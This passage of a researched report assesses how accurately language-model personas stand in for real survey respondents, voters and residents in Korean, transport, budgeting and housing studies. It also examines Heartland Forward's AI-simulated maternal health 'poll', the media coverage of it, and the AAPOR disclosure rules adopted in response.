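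In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a Korean model from LG, answer questions from the 2024 Korea Media Panel Survey as about 8,000 of these personas, using the original Korean wording. They compared the answers with those from the survey's national probability sample of 8,693 people, and weighted the synthetic answers so that each age and sex group counted for its real share.

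The average error across eight yes/no questions about media and AI use was 17.0 points for Gemini and 13.8 for EXAONE. The table shows a later run with 1,141 of the personas, in which Gemini's average error was about the same. Kim and Cho also tried shuffling the questions in that run.

| People who use | Real survey | Gemini, fixed order | Gemini, shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (among streaming users) | 93% | 100% | 100% |
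| Messaging apps | 93% | 98% | 98% |
| Video streaming | 89% | 64% | 63% |
| Short videos (among streaming users) | 70% | 33% | 60% |
| Social networks | 61% | 50% | 53% |
| Paid content subscriptions | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Generative AI | 14% | 41% | 47% |
| Metaverse services | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Both models got the order of popularity roughly right, and Gemini was close on YouTube and messaging, but its figure for generative AI use was nearly three times the real one. Timing may be part of the reason, since real use reached 32% a year later, closer to the simulated figure. Wording can also strongly affect a simulated answer. The survey question on short videos used the term "OTT service", which Koreans associate with subscription services such as Netflix. When Kim and Cho removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok instead, Gemini's figure rose from 32% to 77%. They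 didn't test the new wording on real people, so they can't say how much a real public's answers would change.

Gemini also exaggerated the link between youth and technology. It overestimated AI use among people in their twenties by 47 percentage points and underestimated streaming among people in their sixties by 64. EXAONE's errors depended less on age, but its simulated respondents answered yes too often overall. On attitudes, such as how useful people expect new technology to be, both models' averages were off by nearly 0.4 points on a five-point scale, in opposite directions.

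When Kim and Cho gave every age and sex group the national average, the error for those groups was 11.6 points, compared with 18.3 for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Simulating realistic people therefore produced worse estimates than ignoring the differences between groups. The life stories did help a little, since personas with only age and sex had errors of about 22 points.

On the six questions that the previous year's survey had also asked, the previous year's answers were off by 3.7 points, while the two models were off by more than 13. Kim and Cho also used 30% of the real survey to correct Gemini's panel, which cut its error to 4.9 points, but those real answers alone had an error of 3.6. The corrected panels were more accurate than a good statistical estimate from the same real responses only when fewer than about 250 to 860 responses were available, depending on the model, and then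 by at most 2.3 points. That gain could still be useful to a planner with a tiny local sample, since a panel of 8,000 costs about $25.

### Why the right census mix is not enough

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) used the census records of 794,342 Koreans of voting age to create synthetic voters. These voters matched the census to within 1.5 percentage points on age, sex, province, education and marital status, but with a plain prompt, 97% of the political moderates voted for progressive candidates. A prompt with more balanced descriptions of moderates and clearer information about the parties reduced this to 59%, and the simulation gave the correct winner in all three presidential elections Kang tested.

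The model was much worse at telling regions apart in parliamentary elections. South Korea's south-east is a conservative stronghold and its south-west a progressive one. In the 2022 presidential election, North Gyeongsang voted 72% conservative and South Jeolla 86% progressive. The simulation underestimated the dominant party's support in both regions, although the model had information on where each simulated voter lived.

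Kang traces the divide to the 1960s and 1970s, when the government favoured the south-east for industrial investment. A census doesn't record that history, and models tend to overuse the traits it does record, as Chen and colleagues found for nearly every combination of question and group. A simulated map is therefore likely to exaggerate the differences between old and young neighbourhoods and miss those that come from local history. Two districts with the same ages and incomes would probably get much the same simulated answer about a bus lane, even if residents of one had spent ten years fighting over a bypass.

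## Transport and energy policies judged by simulated residents

Residents of a town have to share one sales tax and one bus network, so when they disagree, a planner has to learn what each group wants and choose a rule for combining those wishes into one decision. A simulation can go wrong at either step. Some builders of these simulations have checked their results against real residents' answers, but others have checked them only against an economic model, or not at all.

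### Ten stakeholders in one prompt

In an early proposal, *Synthetic Participatory Planning of Shared Automated Electric Mobility Systems*, Yu and McKinley (2024) had GPT-4-turbo plan a network of shared, self-driving electric vehicles for Montreal up to 2044. They prompted the model to create ten stakeholders as "digital avatars". It produced mostly professionals, such as a city planner, a transport engineer and a technology entrepreneur, plus one "community representative" for residents.

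The next prompt specified a three-round Delphi process, in which participants answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. From this the model produced objectives and a weight for each. After simulating a brainstorming session, which the prompt set at 90 minutes, it wrote three plans and scored them from 0 to 10.

*plan's score = sum over objectives of (weight × score on that objective)*

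| Objective | Weight | Environmental plan | Equity plan | Technology plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow | 0.15 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Environment | 0.15 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Equity | 0.10 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Infrastructure integration | 0.30 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| New technology | 0.30 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted score | | 7.75 | 5.55 | 7.60 |

The environmental plan has the highest score, by 0.15. Moving 0.10 of the weight from infrastructure to traffic flow would put the technology plan ahead, 7.70 to 7.55. The equity plan would have the highest score only if equity carried more than 57% of the weight and the other objectives kept their relative weights.

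The weights depend on which avatars the model creates. When Yu and McKinley asked for a single stakeholder, the model usually created an urban planner, and the favoured plans suited a planner's expertise. Larger teams of avatars spread the weights more evenly. Across many runs, safety was among the most heavily weighted objectives. But the published example has no safety objective, even though one of its ten avatars was a public safety official. Another run could easily have recommended a different plan.

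The researchers compared the output with that of a single simulated expert and with their own runs under other settings. They conclude that avatars "significantly broaden stakeholder engagement", but no real Montrealers or other stakeholders took part. At most, the method might remind planners of objectives to raise with real people.

### A transit referendum in Chicago and Houston

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated one voter for each neighbourhood, 77 in Chicago and 88 in Houston. They asked the voters to rank five of 27 policies, each combining one of three sales tax rates, one of three bus fares and one of three fees per car trip. The prompt included the travel times and costs that an economic model had predicted under each policy. The voters were told to consider their community's disposable income, its spending on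 non-essentials and its access to places such as shops and workplaces.

The researchers counted the ballots by instant runoff. If no policy has a majority of first choices, this method eliminates the one with the fewest and passes its ballots to their next choices, repeating until one policy has a majority.

| | Sales tax | Bus fare | Fee per car trip | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago today | 1% | $1.25 | $0 | |
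| Chicago, GPT-4o | 1% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 10 of 10 |
| Chicago, Claude 3.5 | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | 6 of 10 |
| Chicago, highest total benefit in the economic model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 | |
| Houston, GPT-4o | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 | 10 of 10 |
| Houston, best policy in the economic model | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 | |

In six of ten rounds, Claude's agents chose a tax rate half as high as the one GPT-4o's agents chose. In the other four, both groups chose the same policy. After the researchers added local figures on income, spending and transit use, the two groups never chose the same policy. GPT-4o's agents still chose the 1% tax, but with double the driver fee in two rounds, while Claude's chose the 0.5% tax every time.

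The 77 simulated communities also disagreed very little. Every ballot had to list five policies, so perfect agreement would put all the votes on the same five. The published entropy figures, which measure how widely the votes spread, imply that GPT-4o's votes were about as dispersed as if they were split equally among 6.7 policies. For Claude, the equivalent was about 16. A GPT-4o simulation of a generic "average" Chicagoan produced the same winners, equally often, as the 77 communities with local data.

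Income had a tiny effect on GPT-4o's votes. The study's regression predicts that a community where every household earned under $25,000 would want a sales tax only 0.033 percentage points lower than one with no such households, other things being equal. With local data, this preference almost disappeared in the coefficients, although Yan and colleagues write that the data reinforced it.

They suggest that the difference between the cities may reflect an awareness of local politics. That is possible, but the agents in Houston chose the highest available fee on drivers in every round, even though only 4% of trips there are by transit. It isn't obvious that residents would favour a fee that nearly all travellers would have to pay.

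### How the rule and the personas pick the winner

Yan and colleagues also tried approval voting in Chicago, where agents list the policies they support. With GPT-4o, the winner was the same whether agents had to approve exactly five policies or could approve any number. This offers little reassurance, because voters who nearly all agree will elect the same winner under almost any rule.

The rule matters more when groups disagree. Suppose a council asks 100 synthetic residents to rank three plans:

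| Personas | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drivers | Car park | Cheaper fares | Bus lane |
| 35 renters without cars | Bus lane | Cheaper fares | Car park |
| 25 pensioners | Cheaper fares | Bus lane | Car park |

- If the plan with the most first choices wins, the council builds the car park, with 40 votes.
- Under instant runoff, cheaper fares drop out, the pensioners' ballots go to the bus lane, and it wins by 60 to 40.
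- If everyone approves their top two plans, cheaper fares win with 100 approvals, ahead of the bus lane with 60.

The mix of personas can also change the result. If the builder changed just six of the 100 personas, to give 29 renters and 31 pensioners, and kept each group's preferences the same, the bus lane would drop out first under instant runoff. Cheaper fares would then beat the car park by 60 to 40.

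### Why an economic model can't stand in for residents

Yan and colleagues judged the simulated referendums against the economic model that had supplied the travel figures. The model ranks policies by their total benefit to travellers, among other measures, and the policy that won in Chicago scored close to the best on total benefit. The researchers had fitted the model to real data on ridership and transit budgets, so its travel forecasts have some support. But it contains no information about which taxes people would vote for. A resident could believe every forecast and still oppose a higher sales tax because they distrust the transit agency.

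The comparison isn't independent either. The agents read travel times and costs that the same model had calculated, so some agreement is likely.

Planners' models often recommend policies the public won't accept, and the researchers wanted to address this problem. Planners could not identify such policies with a simulation that always agreed with the economic model. But disagreement is also hard to interpret. The agents preferred lower taxes than the economic model recommended, which might reflect the views of Chicagoans or a tendency of the language models. Columbia's digital twins, by contrast, were too willing to pay taxes for healthcare. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how well the agents' preferences match those of real communities, and they suggest checking with surveys.

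### Simulated support that keeps rising

A simulation can also start from real opinions and then drift away from them. In *From Survey Personas to LLM Agents*, Torkayesh, Offermann and colleagues (2026) built GPT-4o mini agents from 514 German survey respondents, using 57 facts about each. The agents rated their support for a party that wanted to phase out new combustion-engine cars, on a scale from 1 to 6. Each agent started with the real person's answer. In each of 16 simulated quarters, it saw its recent answers and the current national and state results, then answered again.

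Support rose strongly even when the simulation included no outside events. With German prompts and neutral summaries, most agents that started in the middle of the scale ended at 6. With English prompts and neutral summaries, the answers spread more evenly from 4 to 6. One agent that started at 6 stayed there when the English summary emphasized climate, but dropped to 4 in the third round when the summary was neutral.

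Feedback could explain part of the rise. If an agent moves towards the majority it has just seen, the next agents see a larger majority. The model may also favour the policy, and the published comparisons don't separate the two causes. They check the simulated answers against the starting survey, so they can't show whether real Germans changed their minds in the same way. Six of the 16 simulated quarters had already passed when the study appeared in August 2026, so a second survey could have tested the early results.

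### Dutch tenants and British heating

*Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated answers with those of real residents, using a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants about energy-saving renovations. Each persona combined a type of worry with a type of hoped-for benefit. For example, a "Financially Alarmed" tenant expects higher rent and service charges, while an "Immediate Utility Seeker" wants a warmer home and lower energy use.

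The models predicted how tenants would answer questions on a five-point scale, such as how much they cared about a warmer home. The researchers further trained two small models on 4,600 of the real answers and tested them on the rest. The last row of the table is a baseline calculated from the percentage of real tenants who gave each answer.

| | Exact match | Within one point | Average error (points) |
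|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no persona | 25% | 68% | 1.48 |
| GPT-3.5, persona and reasoning | 31% | 74% | 1.03 |
| Ministral 8B, trained on tenants' answers | 37% | 76% | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on tenants' answers with a reward for close guesses | 36% | 78% | 0.87 |
| Always answering "neutral" | 36% | 73% | 0.91 |

Personas improved GPT-3.5's predictions a lot, but its average error was still larger than that of a rule that gives every tenant the middle answer. Training on thousands of real answers brought the other models only slightly ahead of that rule. Even this small lead may be overstated, because Xia and colleagues assigned personas partly from tenants' own survey answers. For example, describing a persona as alarmed about rent reveals much of the answer to a question about rent.

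The simulation's errors were largest for tenants with strong views. When tenants were grouped by their worries, it was least accurate for the "Financially Alarmed" and the "Confident Acceptors", who see few obstacles, and most accurate for the undecided. A landlord using the simulation would get the least reliable predictions for the tenants most likely to refuse a renovation.

*Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) tested whether models could predict people's choices between options with explicit costs. In the British survey it used, 561 people chose, for example, between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump with different prices, subsidies and emissions. The survey data were unpublished, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 77% accuracy,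 compared with 33% for guessing among three options. The researchers still judged the models too inaccurate for practical use. Information about a person's earlier choices helped the models most, while longer prompts with more facts could lower accuracy.

### Simulated votes on city projects

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a city's budget. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier experiment in which 180 Zurich students voted on 24 projects with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. Each simulated voter's persona included a student's district, preferred type of project and concern about cost.

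With personas, GPT-4's ranking of the projects had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.54 with the students' ranking, so it put about 77% of project pairs in the same order. Without personas, the correlation was 0.39, or about 70% of pairs, and GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects. LLaMA-2's correlation was only 0.12 with personas, and its ranking changed drastically when the researchers reversed the list of projects.

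Personas also made GPT-4's simulated voters too self-interested. Real students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or preferred category, while the simulated voters gave a larger share. This is a serious error for a shared budget, because it underestimates people's willingness to fund projects that mainly benefit others.

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used six language models to simulate 505 voters from a real 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland. In that vote, 1,703 residents each distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The 505 were those who had also described themselves and their preferences in a survey.

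They measured what share of a voter's preferences for one project over another also appeared in the simulated ballot. The average was 5.7% for the Aarau vote, compared with 28% in a survey about five projects and 84.5% in US presidential elections. If a real voter approved three of the 33 projects, a random ballot naming three would reproduce about 8.5% of those preferences on average. The models therefore seem to have done no better than chance at predicting individual Aarau ballots.

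The winning projects matched much better, especially under "equal shares", the rule Aarau used. This rule divides the budget equally among voters, and a project can win if its supporters' shares cover its cost. With 1,000 voters and 50,000 francs, each voter controls 50 francs, so 100 supporters could fund a 5,000-franc project that the other 900 did not support. A simpler "greedy" rule funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the simulated and real outcomes were 69.9% consistent on average, which Majumdar and colleagues report as 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

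The researchers conclude that fair voting rules make outcomes more resilient to AI errors. But under equal shares, one of these rules, outcomes also change little when most voters are missing, because cheap projects need so few supporters. When 80% of Aarau's voters were left out of the count, 84% of the winning projects still won. Some of the agreement between simulated and real outcomes therefore comes from the rule rather than from accurate simulated voters. A conventional machine-learning model predicted both individual ballots and outcomes slightly better than the language models did.

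Majumdar and colleagues also removed voters with low engagement, trust or digital skills and replaced them with simulated ones, to see whether AI could represent people who don't vote. This recovered more of the original result than replacing random voters did. But everyone they removed had voted, and residents who don't vote may want different projects.

### Affordable housing near home

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of simulated residents on a planning question. It compares eight open-weight models with 843 Americans who had said how much they would support affordable housing two miles from home and an eighth of a mile from home. The models answered the same questions using personas that specified a political party and whether the person rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright.

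Real people's support fell by 0.47 points on a four-point scale when the housing was closer, and it fell further among owners than renters. The researchers focused on this difference, and Qwen 2.5 14B was the only model to come close enough to meet the standard they had set in advance.

| Extra fall in support among owners (points) | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
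| Real people | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The average looks good because Qwen's errors for Republicans and independents largely cancel out. A planner relying on Qwen would expect Republican owners and renters to react almost identically to nearby housing, but their reactions differed more than those of owners and renters in either of the other groups.

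Within the groups, about 56% of Qwen's answers on the two local proposals would have had to change to match the real percentages, compared with about 10% for two same-sized samples of real people. In a typical group, Qwen's answers also had only about a tenth of the variance of real people's answers. The short personas probably explain some of this.

Question order also affected Qwen's answers. The extra fall among owners was only about 0.06 points when Qwen answered about the nearby housing first, but about 0.43 when it answered about the distant housing first. Qwen's result matched the human one only after the researchers averaged the two orders. The real respondents showed no clear order effect. Asking for an explanation before the answer changed 21% of Qwen's choices and up to 35% of the choices made by the two other models tested this way.

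Some models often failed to give usable answers. Cai and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to answer for 180 sets of matched personas, each with four versions of the preceding questions. Only 29 sets were complete, and all 29 represented Democrats. Discarding the incomplete sets, a routine clean-up step, would have removed every Republican and independent from the simulated public.

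## A maternal health poll with no respondents

Researchers built most of the simulated publics described so far, and they usually published enough about their methods for others to find the errors. In March 2026, Heartland Forward, a nonprofit policy group in Bentonville, Arkansas, released a "poll" whose answers came from a computer simulation by a company called Aaru. The group was starting a five-year campaign to halve the US maternal mortality rate, and the simulated respondents strongly supported the reforms it wanted.

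### How a simulation became news

Heartland Forward (2026) announced the results on March 19 in a press release that described a "massive, bipartisan groundswell" of support and had a section headed "A Clear National Mandate". *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), a separate findings sheet, contained the numbers.

| What the simulated Americans answered | Share |
|---|---|
| Maternal mortality is a serious problem | 88% |
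| Support more federal funding to reduce it | 78.8% |
| Support longer Medicaid coverage after birth | 75.7% |
| Support paid maternity leave from employers | 79.2% |
| Had complications in pregnancy or childbirth, or someone close did | nearly 60% |
| Trust physicians | 52.6% |
| "Extremely concerned", Black respondents | 51.1% |
| "Extremely concerned", white respondents | 28.8% |

Heartland Forward also claimed a policy consensus because support for the three policies stayed above two-thirds in "all 15 geographies tested". But the press release describes fifteen audience segments defined by geography, race, gender, insurance status and education. If those are the same fifteen, some of the "geographies" were demographic groups rather than places.

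The group did disclose the simulation near the end of both documents. The press release mentions a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", and the findings sheet explains that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals using real demographic and behavioural data. But neither document uses the words "artificial intelligence" or "AI", or says that nobody answered the questions. The sheet presents Aaru's method as a way to "expand" the small dataset of a traditional poll, so a reader could easily assume that Aaru had interviewed some people first.

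The news site Axios covered the launch the same day in *Olivia Walton* (2026), an interview with the founder of Heartland Forward's maternal health centre. The story reported findings by Aaru that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, but did not explain what Aaru was. Axios later added a description of Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" and an editor's note about the change. The corrected sentence still presents the result as a fact about what most people think.

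On March 31 a local Axios story, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated the 88% figure and the two-thirds support for the policies, attributing both to Heartland Forward without mentioning a simulation. It also reported that Arkansas was the only state that had not extended Medicaid coverage after birth from 60 days to a year, and that a state representative wanted to introduce a bill to do so in 2027. A legislator who read the story could reasonably have taken the simulated support as evidence of what voters wanted.

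### What the percentages could show

A figure like 78.8% looks like a precise measurement. If the decimal meant that the true figure was within 0.05 points, a pollster would need a random sample of about 2.6 million people to justify it:

*1.96² × 0.788 × 0.212 ÷ 0.0005² ≈ 2.6 million*

Real pollsters sometimes publish decimals too, but readers can use the sample size and margin of error to judge how seriously to take them. Heartland Forward published neither. A margin of sampling error would have meant little here anyway, because simulating more people doesn't correct a model's mistakes. For the same reason, the "targeted oversamples" (extra respondents) in nine Southern states wouldn't have made the results there much more reliable.

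The finding that Axios reported, that a majority trust physicians, was also one of the weakest. That majority is only 2.6 points above half, while the average error in THESEUS, Verasight's best simulation, was 6.6 points. The finding of majority support for federal funding is much safer, since that support is more than 28 points above half. The 22-point gap between Black and white concern could be too large or too small, since some simulations exaggerate group differences, as Smith found at Pew, and others understate them.

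Some of the questions asked about experiences rather than opinions. The press release attributed the simulated answers about complications to "Nearly 60% of Americans", and Heartland Forward used a rural figure of 67.7% as evidence that the crisis affects rural communities more directly. The simulated people have never been pregnant and have no sisters or friends who have. At best, the software estimated how many real people would report complications, which a health survey could have measured. The group also concluded that awareness was lowest in some of the places with the highest death rates, without testing what anyone there knew. Columbia's digital twins tended to show knowledge that their human counterparts lacked, so a simulation is a poor guide to where to run an information campaign.

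Heartland Forward may still have been right about the public's general view. In July its campaign commissioned a survey of 1,001 registered voters from KAConsulting, Republican pollster Kellyanne Conway's firm. Axios reported in *Poll* (2026) that 77% thought maternal health needed to improve, and that 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. The survey can't confirm the 78.8%, because the published questions were different and the sponsor was the same, but it does suggest broad support for reform.

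It also weakens the case for simulating the public, because interviewing the 1,001 voters took only five days. The survey also measured how opinions changed. After voters read facts about maternal deaths, the share who wanted improvement rose to 86%, and it rose 21 points among Republican women. A simulation could have predicted a rise, but the campaign would still have had to show real voters the facts to check the prediction.

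The origin of the figures matters even if they were roughly accurate, because they supported requests for public money and changes to Medicaid. Heartland Forward's president, Angie Cooper, concluded from them that "the public is ready for action". Axios reported that the campaign later announced a partnership with the federal health department, and in September it pledged $100 million of its own, according to La Nación's *Healthy Moms, Healthy Babies pledges $100M to cut US maternal mortality rate* (2026). A legislator who reads that 78.8% of Americans support federal funding will probably assume that voters were surveyed, but none were.

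### Aaru's evidence

Aaru is a New York start-up that New Statesman (2026) describes as a billion-dollar company. Its public account, *How a simulation works*, explains how the company builds and tests a simulated population but doesn't discuss the maternal health study.

Aaru combines public statistics with licensed data on purchases, visits to shops and other places, online searches and media use. A model learns which traits occur together, so that it doesn't, for example, put retirees in classrooms. Aaru then trains the model to match both individual responses and the totals for whole populations. The company tests whether the model can predict data held back during development. For each client, it sets accuracy criteria before interpreting the results and compares the simulation with any available past research or live tests.

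This is more careful than telling a chatbot to answer as a 40-year-old from Kentucky, and it makes the omissions in Heartland Forward's documents harder to excuse. If Aaru followed its own procedure, it had accuracy criteria and comparisons that Heartland Forward could have published. Aaru also acknowledges that bias in its sources still limits its model, and promises to report gaps in the evidence instead of folding them into a general claim of accuracy. In its findings sheet, Heartland Forward calls Aaru's data "exceptionally accurate" and claims that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to bias, respondent fatigue or interviewer effects. The approach avoids respondent fatigue and interviewer effects only because it had no respondents or interviewers.

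Aaru describes only one test in detail, a reconstruction of a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. Aaru completed it in a day without seeing the answers, and the median Spearman correlation with the real results was 0.90. A Spearman correlation compares only the order of the results, so adding 20 points to every one of Aaru's figures would not change it. Wealthy investors' views on money are also very different from the general public's views on Medicaid.

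### Prediction and measurement

FiftyPlusOne, which averages polls and forecasts elections, responded within about a week with *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). It had found another AI-generated "poll" from a different organisation that same week, and decided to exclude all such results, including those that mix real and simulated respondents.

FiftyPlusOne would not call even a very accurate simulation a poll, partly because a poll gives the public a way to speak, whereas a simulation predicts what the public would say. It accepts that the prediction may be close and expects some future simulations to be very accurate.

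The other reason is statistical. Averaging polls works because pollsters make partly different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If ten polls each have an independent error of 3 points, the error of their average is about 1 point (3 ÷ √10). If ten simulations all share the same 3-point error, their average is still off by 3 points. Simulations are likely to share errors because they use similar models and data, sometimes including earlier polls. If pollsters then used simulations to adjust their polls, the polls and simulations could end up agreeing while real opinion moved away from both.

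In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, published in the *New York Times* in April, the cultural theorist Leif Weatherby and the computer scientist Benjamin Recht made a broader attack. They opened with the Axios story, called its findings "made up", and argued that opinion data have value only as a summary of what actual people believe. In a passage quoted by Tangermann in *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, they also warned that simulated results could influence public opinion instead of just reporting it. People who read that nearly nine in ten Americans consider something a serious problem may start to see it that way themselves.

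"Made up" is too strong if it means that Aaru's numbers had no basis in data. Recht (2026) makes a fairer version of the objection in a later post, *Frontiers in Making up People*. Using a model to predict an election is fine, because the vote count will show whether it was right, and Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction. But there is no such count for public opinion on maternal health funding. The only way to check a prediction of it is to ask people, and Recht doubts that even real surveys measure such opinions as well as pollsters assume. This doubt doesn't help Aaru's case, because a simulation that imitates survey answers will also imitate their flaws.

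### A rule for the word "poll"

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, was already revising its code of ethics as part of a regular five-year review. Its *Proposed Revision of Code of Professional Ethics Summary* (2026) is dated March 23, four days after Heartland Forward's release. Members voted from May 6 to May 26, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026). AAPOR's *2025–2026 Annual Report* (2026) records that 96% of those voting approved the changes.

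The final version of *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, dated June 2026, defines respondents as human beings. It reserves "poll", "survey" and similar terms for data that come primarily from people, and requires researchers to identify any AI-generated cases. They must also disclose how they generated those cases, how many human responses they collected, and whether anyone checked the AI's output.

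The word "primarily" would allow a pollster to interview 600 people, simulate another 400 and still call the result a poll, as long as the description made clear that some respondents weren't human. FiftyPlusOne would reject that poll.

Members also approved a weaker disclosure rule than AAPOR had first proposed. The March draft would have required pollsters who had not used AI to collect or process data to say so. The final code drops this requirement, so when a pollster doesn't mention AI, readers can't tell whether the pollster used none or failed to disclose it. AAPOR may return to the question soon, because it has replaced its five-year cycle with more frequent reviews, according to its summary of the changes.

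### Checking the release against the required list

In May an AAPOR task force published more detailed guidance, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). It divides disclosures into a required minimum and an "enhanced" list for studies that others should be able to reproduce. Heartland Forward published its findings before either list existed, so the comparison below tests how useful the guidance is, not whether the group broke a rule.

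| Required disclosure | What Heartland Forward published | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks that AI performed | It mentioned simulation, but not AI. | Partly |
| A plain description of AI's role | It described simulated individuals built from real data, but not how they produced answers. | Partly |
| Human oversight or validation, and how it was done | It made a general claim of accuracy and mentioned other uses, such as product testing. It described no check of this study. | No |
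| The number of human respondents | It gave no number and used the word "respondents" for simulated people. | No |
| A clear label on synthetic data | It called the results a "poll" of "Americans" and explained the simulation at the end. | No |

Heartland Forward could have fixed most of this by putting a short note like this above the results: "These figures are predictions from an AI simulation by Aaru. No people answered the questions. Aaru has not compared the answers with a survey on maternal health." The last sentence would depend on what Aaru had done. With that note, Axios would have found it much harder to report the trust figure as an ordinary finding.

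The task force also advises against publishing the number of simulated respondents, because whoever builds the simulation can raise it at will and it is a poor indicator of accuracy. Readers would therefore have been better off without Heartland Forward's figure of "thousands of individuals."

However, the required list omits the model's name and version, the prompts and any known biases, which are all on the enhanced list. Rothschild and colleagues urge academic journals to insist on those items, but a campaign group doesn't publish in journals. Heartland Forward could have met every requirement without revealing the model or a single prompt. Outsiders can't properly judge a simulation without seeing its prompts, because changing a few words in a prompt can change many of the answers. The required list also doesn't include an estimate of error. A builder must disclose whether anyone validated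 the results, but can meet that requirement by saying that no one did.

### Where the rules stop

AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow its code, but only its members, about 2,000 people, have pledged to do so. Anyone can report a violation to AAPOR. Under its *Schedule of Procedures*, a committee of three to five members investigates. AAPOR is a private association, so it can't fine a company or force one to withdraw a release.

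Such a code covers little of the path that the 88% figure took. An AAPOR member who ran a study like Aaru's would have to tell the client what to disclose and try to correct any misleading use of the results. But a client outside AAPOR could still call the study a poll, and journalists could leave out the label even if the client included it. Rothschild and colleagues wrote their guidance for people who run surveys, not for companies that sell AI tools, although they encourage those companies to publish more about their systems.

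Other associations face the same difficulty. Esomar, an international market research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce revised their shared code in 2025. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, automation and concern about fabricated data were among the reasons. But Esomar's *Disciplinary Procedures* (2026) state that it examines complaints about non-members only when it considers this necessary to protect research standards or the reputation of research. It may then ask them to stop. In the United States, the Insights Association's *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) also relies on self-regulation.

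Labelling rules cannot stop a pollster who lies. In August 2026 Median Strategies, a little-known firm, admitted that it had faked polls in two major races. Neal Rothschild (2026), in *Synthetic everything is warping America*, reports that one of the polls gave Francesca Hong a 23-point lead in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which David Crowley won by half a point. In October Wedgewood Polls made a similar admission, and AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication the next day.

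*FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that Wedgewood's invented polls had already entered several major averages, including those of the *New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne. FiftyPlusOne had refused openly simulated polls since March, but that policy couldn't catch a firm that claimed to interview people. FiftyPlusOne exposed Wedgewood by examining raw data the firm had shared. AAPOR's code expects members to share such data on request, but allows them to wait up to a year after publishing their findings, by which time the election or the vote on a Medicaid bill could be over.

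## Officials using simulations to rehearse: Singapore and a campus evacuation

Heartland Forward presented simulation results as a finding about what Americans think. Other organisations use simulated people but say they are not measuring opinion. Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, shows draft announcements to personas so that officials can spot problems before publication. A university emergency team has used a simulated crowd to plan a stadium evacuation.

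Rehearsal requires much less of a simulation than polling does. A tool that suggests ten objections to a draft is useful if two are real ones that nobody in the office had thought of, even if it can't estimate how many people hold them. Suchecki and Florès found synthetic Europeans too predictable to stand in for individuals, but still think synthetic respondents may suit pretesting question wording and suggesting hypotheses for research with real people.

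*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), co-written with Artificial Societies, a synthetic research company, calls this kind of rehearsal exploratory use. A synthetic sample can also replace a human one in a comparison or forecast how a population will respond to a policy, and both uses demand more accuracy. Officials can do all three with the same software, so they can move from rehearsing to forecasting without changing any code.

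### A draft announcement and two personas

GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026, introduces its app, Echo, with the example of a UK government poster from January 2021. The poster was meant to keep people at home during the pandemic. It showed women home-schooling, cleaning and looking after children, while the only man relaxed on a sofa. People took it as a message about who does the housework, and the government withdrew it within days.

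Singapore's agencies usually hold focus groups before a major announcement. Recruiting people, running the sessions and analysing the discussion can take months, so an agency can test only a few versions of a message. The findings may also stay with the team that paid for the research.

Echo gives officials a quicker first check. An officer pastes in a draft, along with any images, and personas representing different kinds of Singaporeans react to it. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where a "red team" attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. GovTech bases the personas on transcripts of real focus groups, so their reactions can be traced to opinions Singaporeans have expressed.

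GovTech tried this on a sample Budget announcement about the Progressive Wage Credit Scheme, under which the government pays part of the cost of raising low wages. The announcement added $2 billion over three years for workers earning up to $3,000 a month. A persona representing the owner of a small or medium-sized business objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally once the funding ended.

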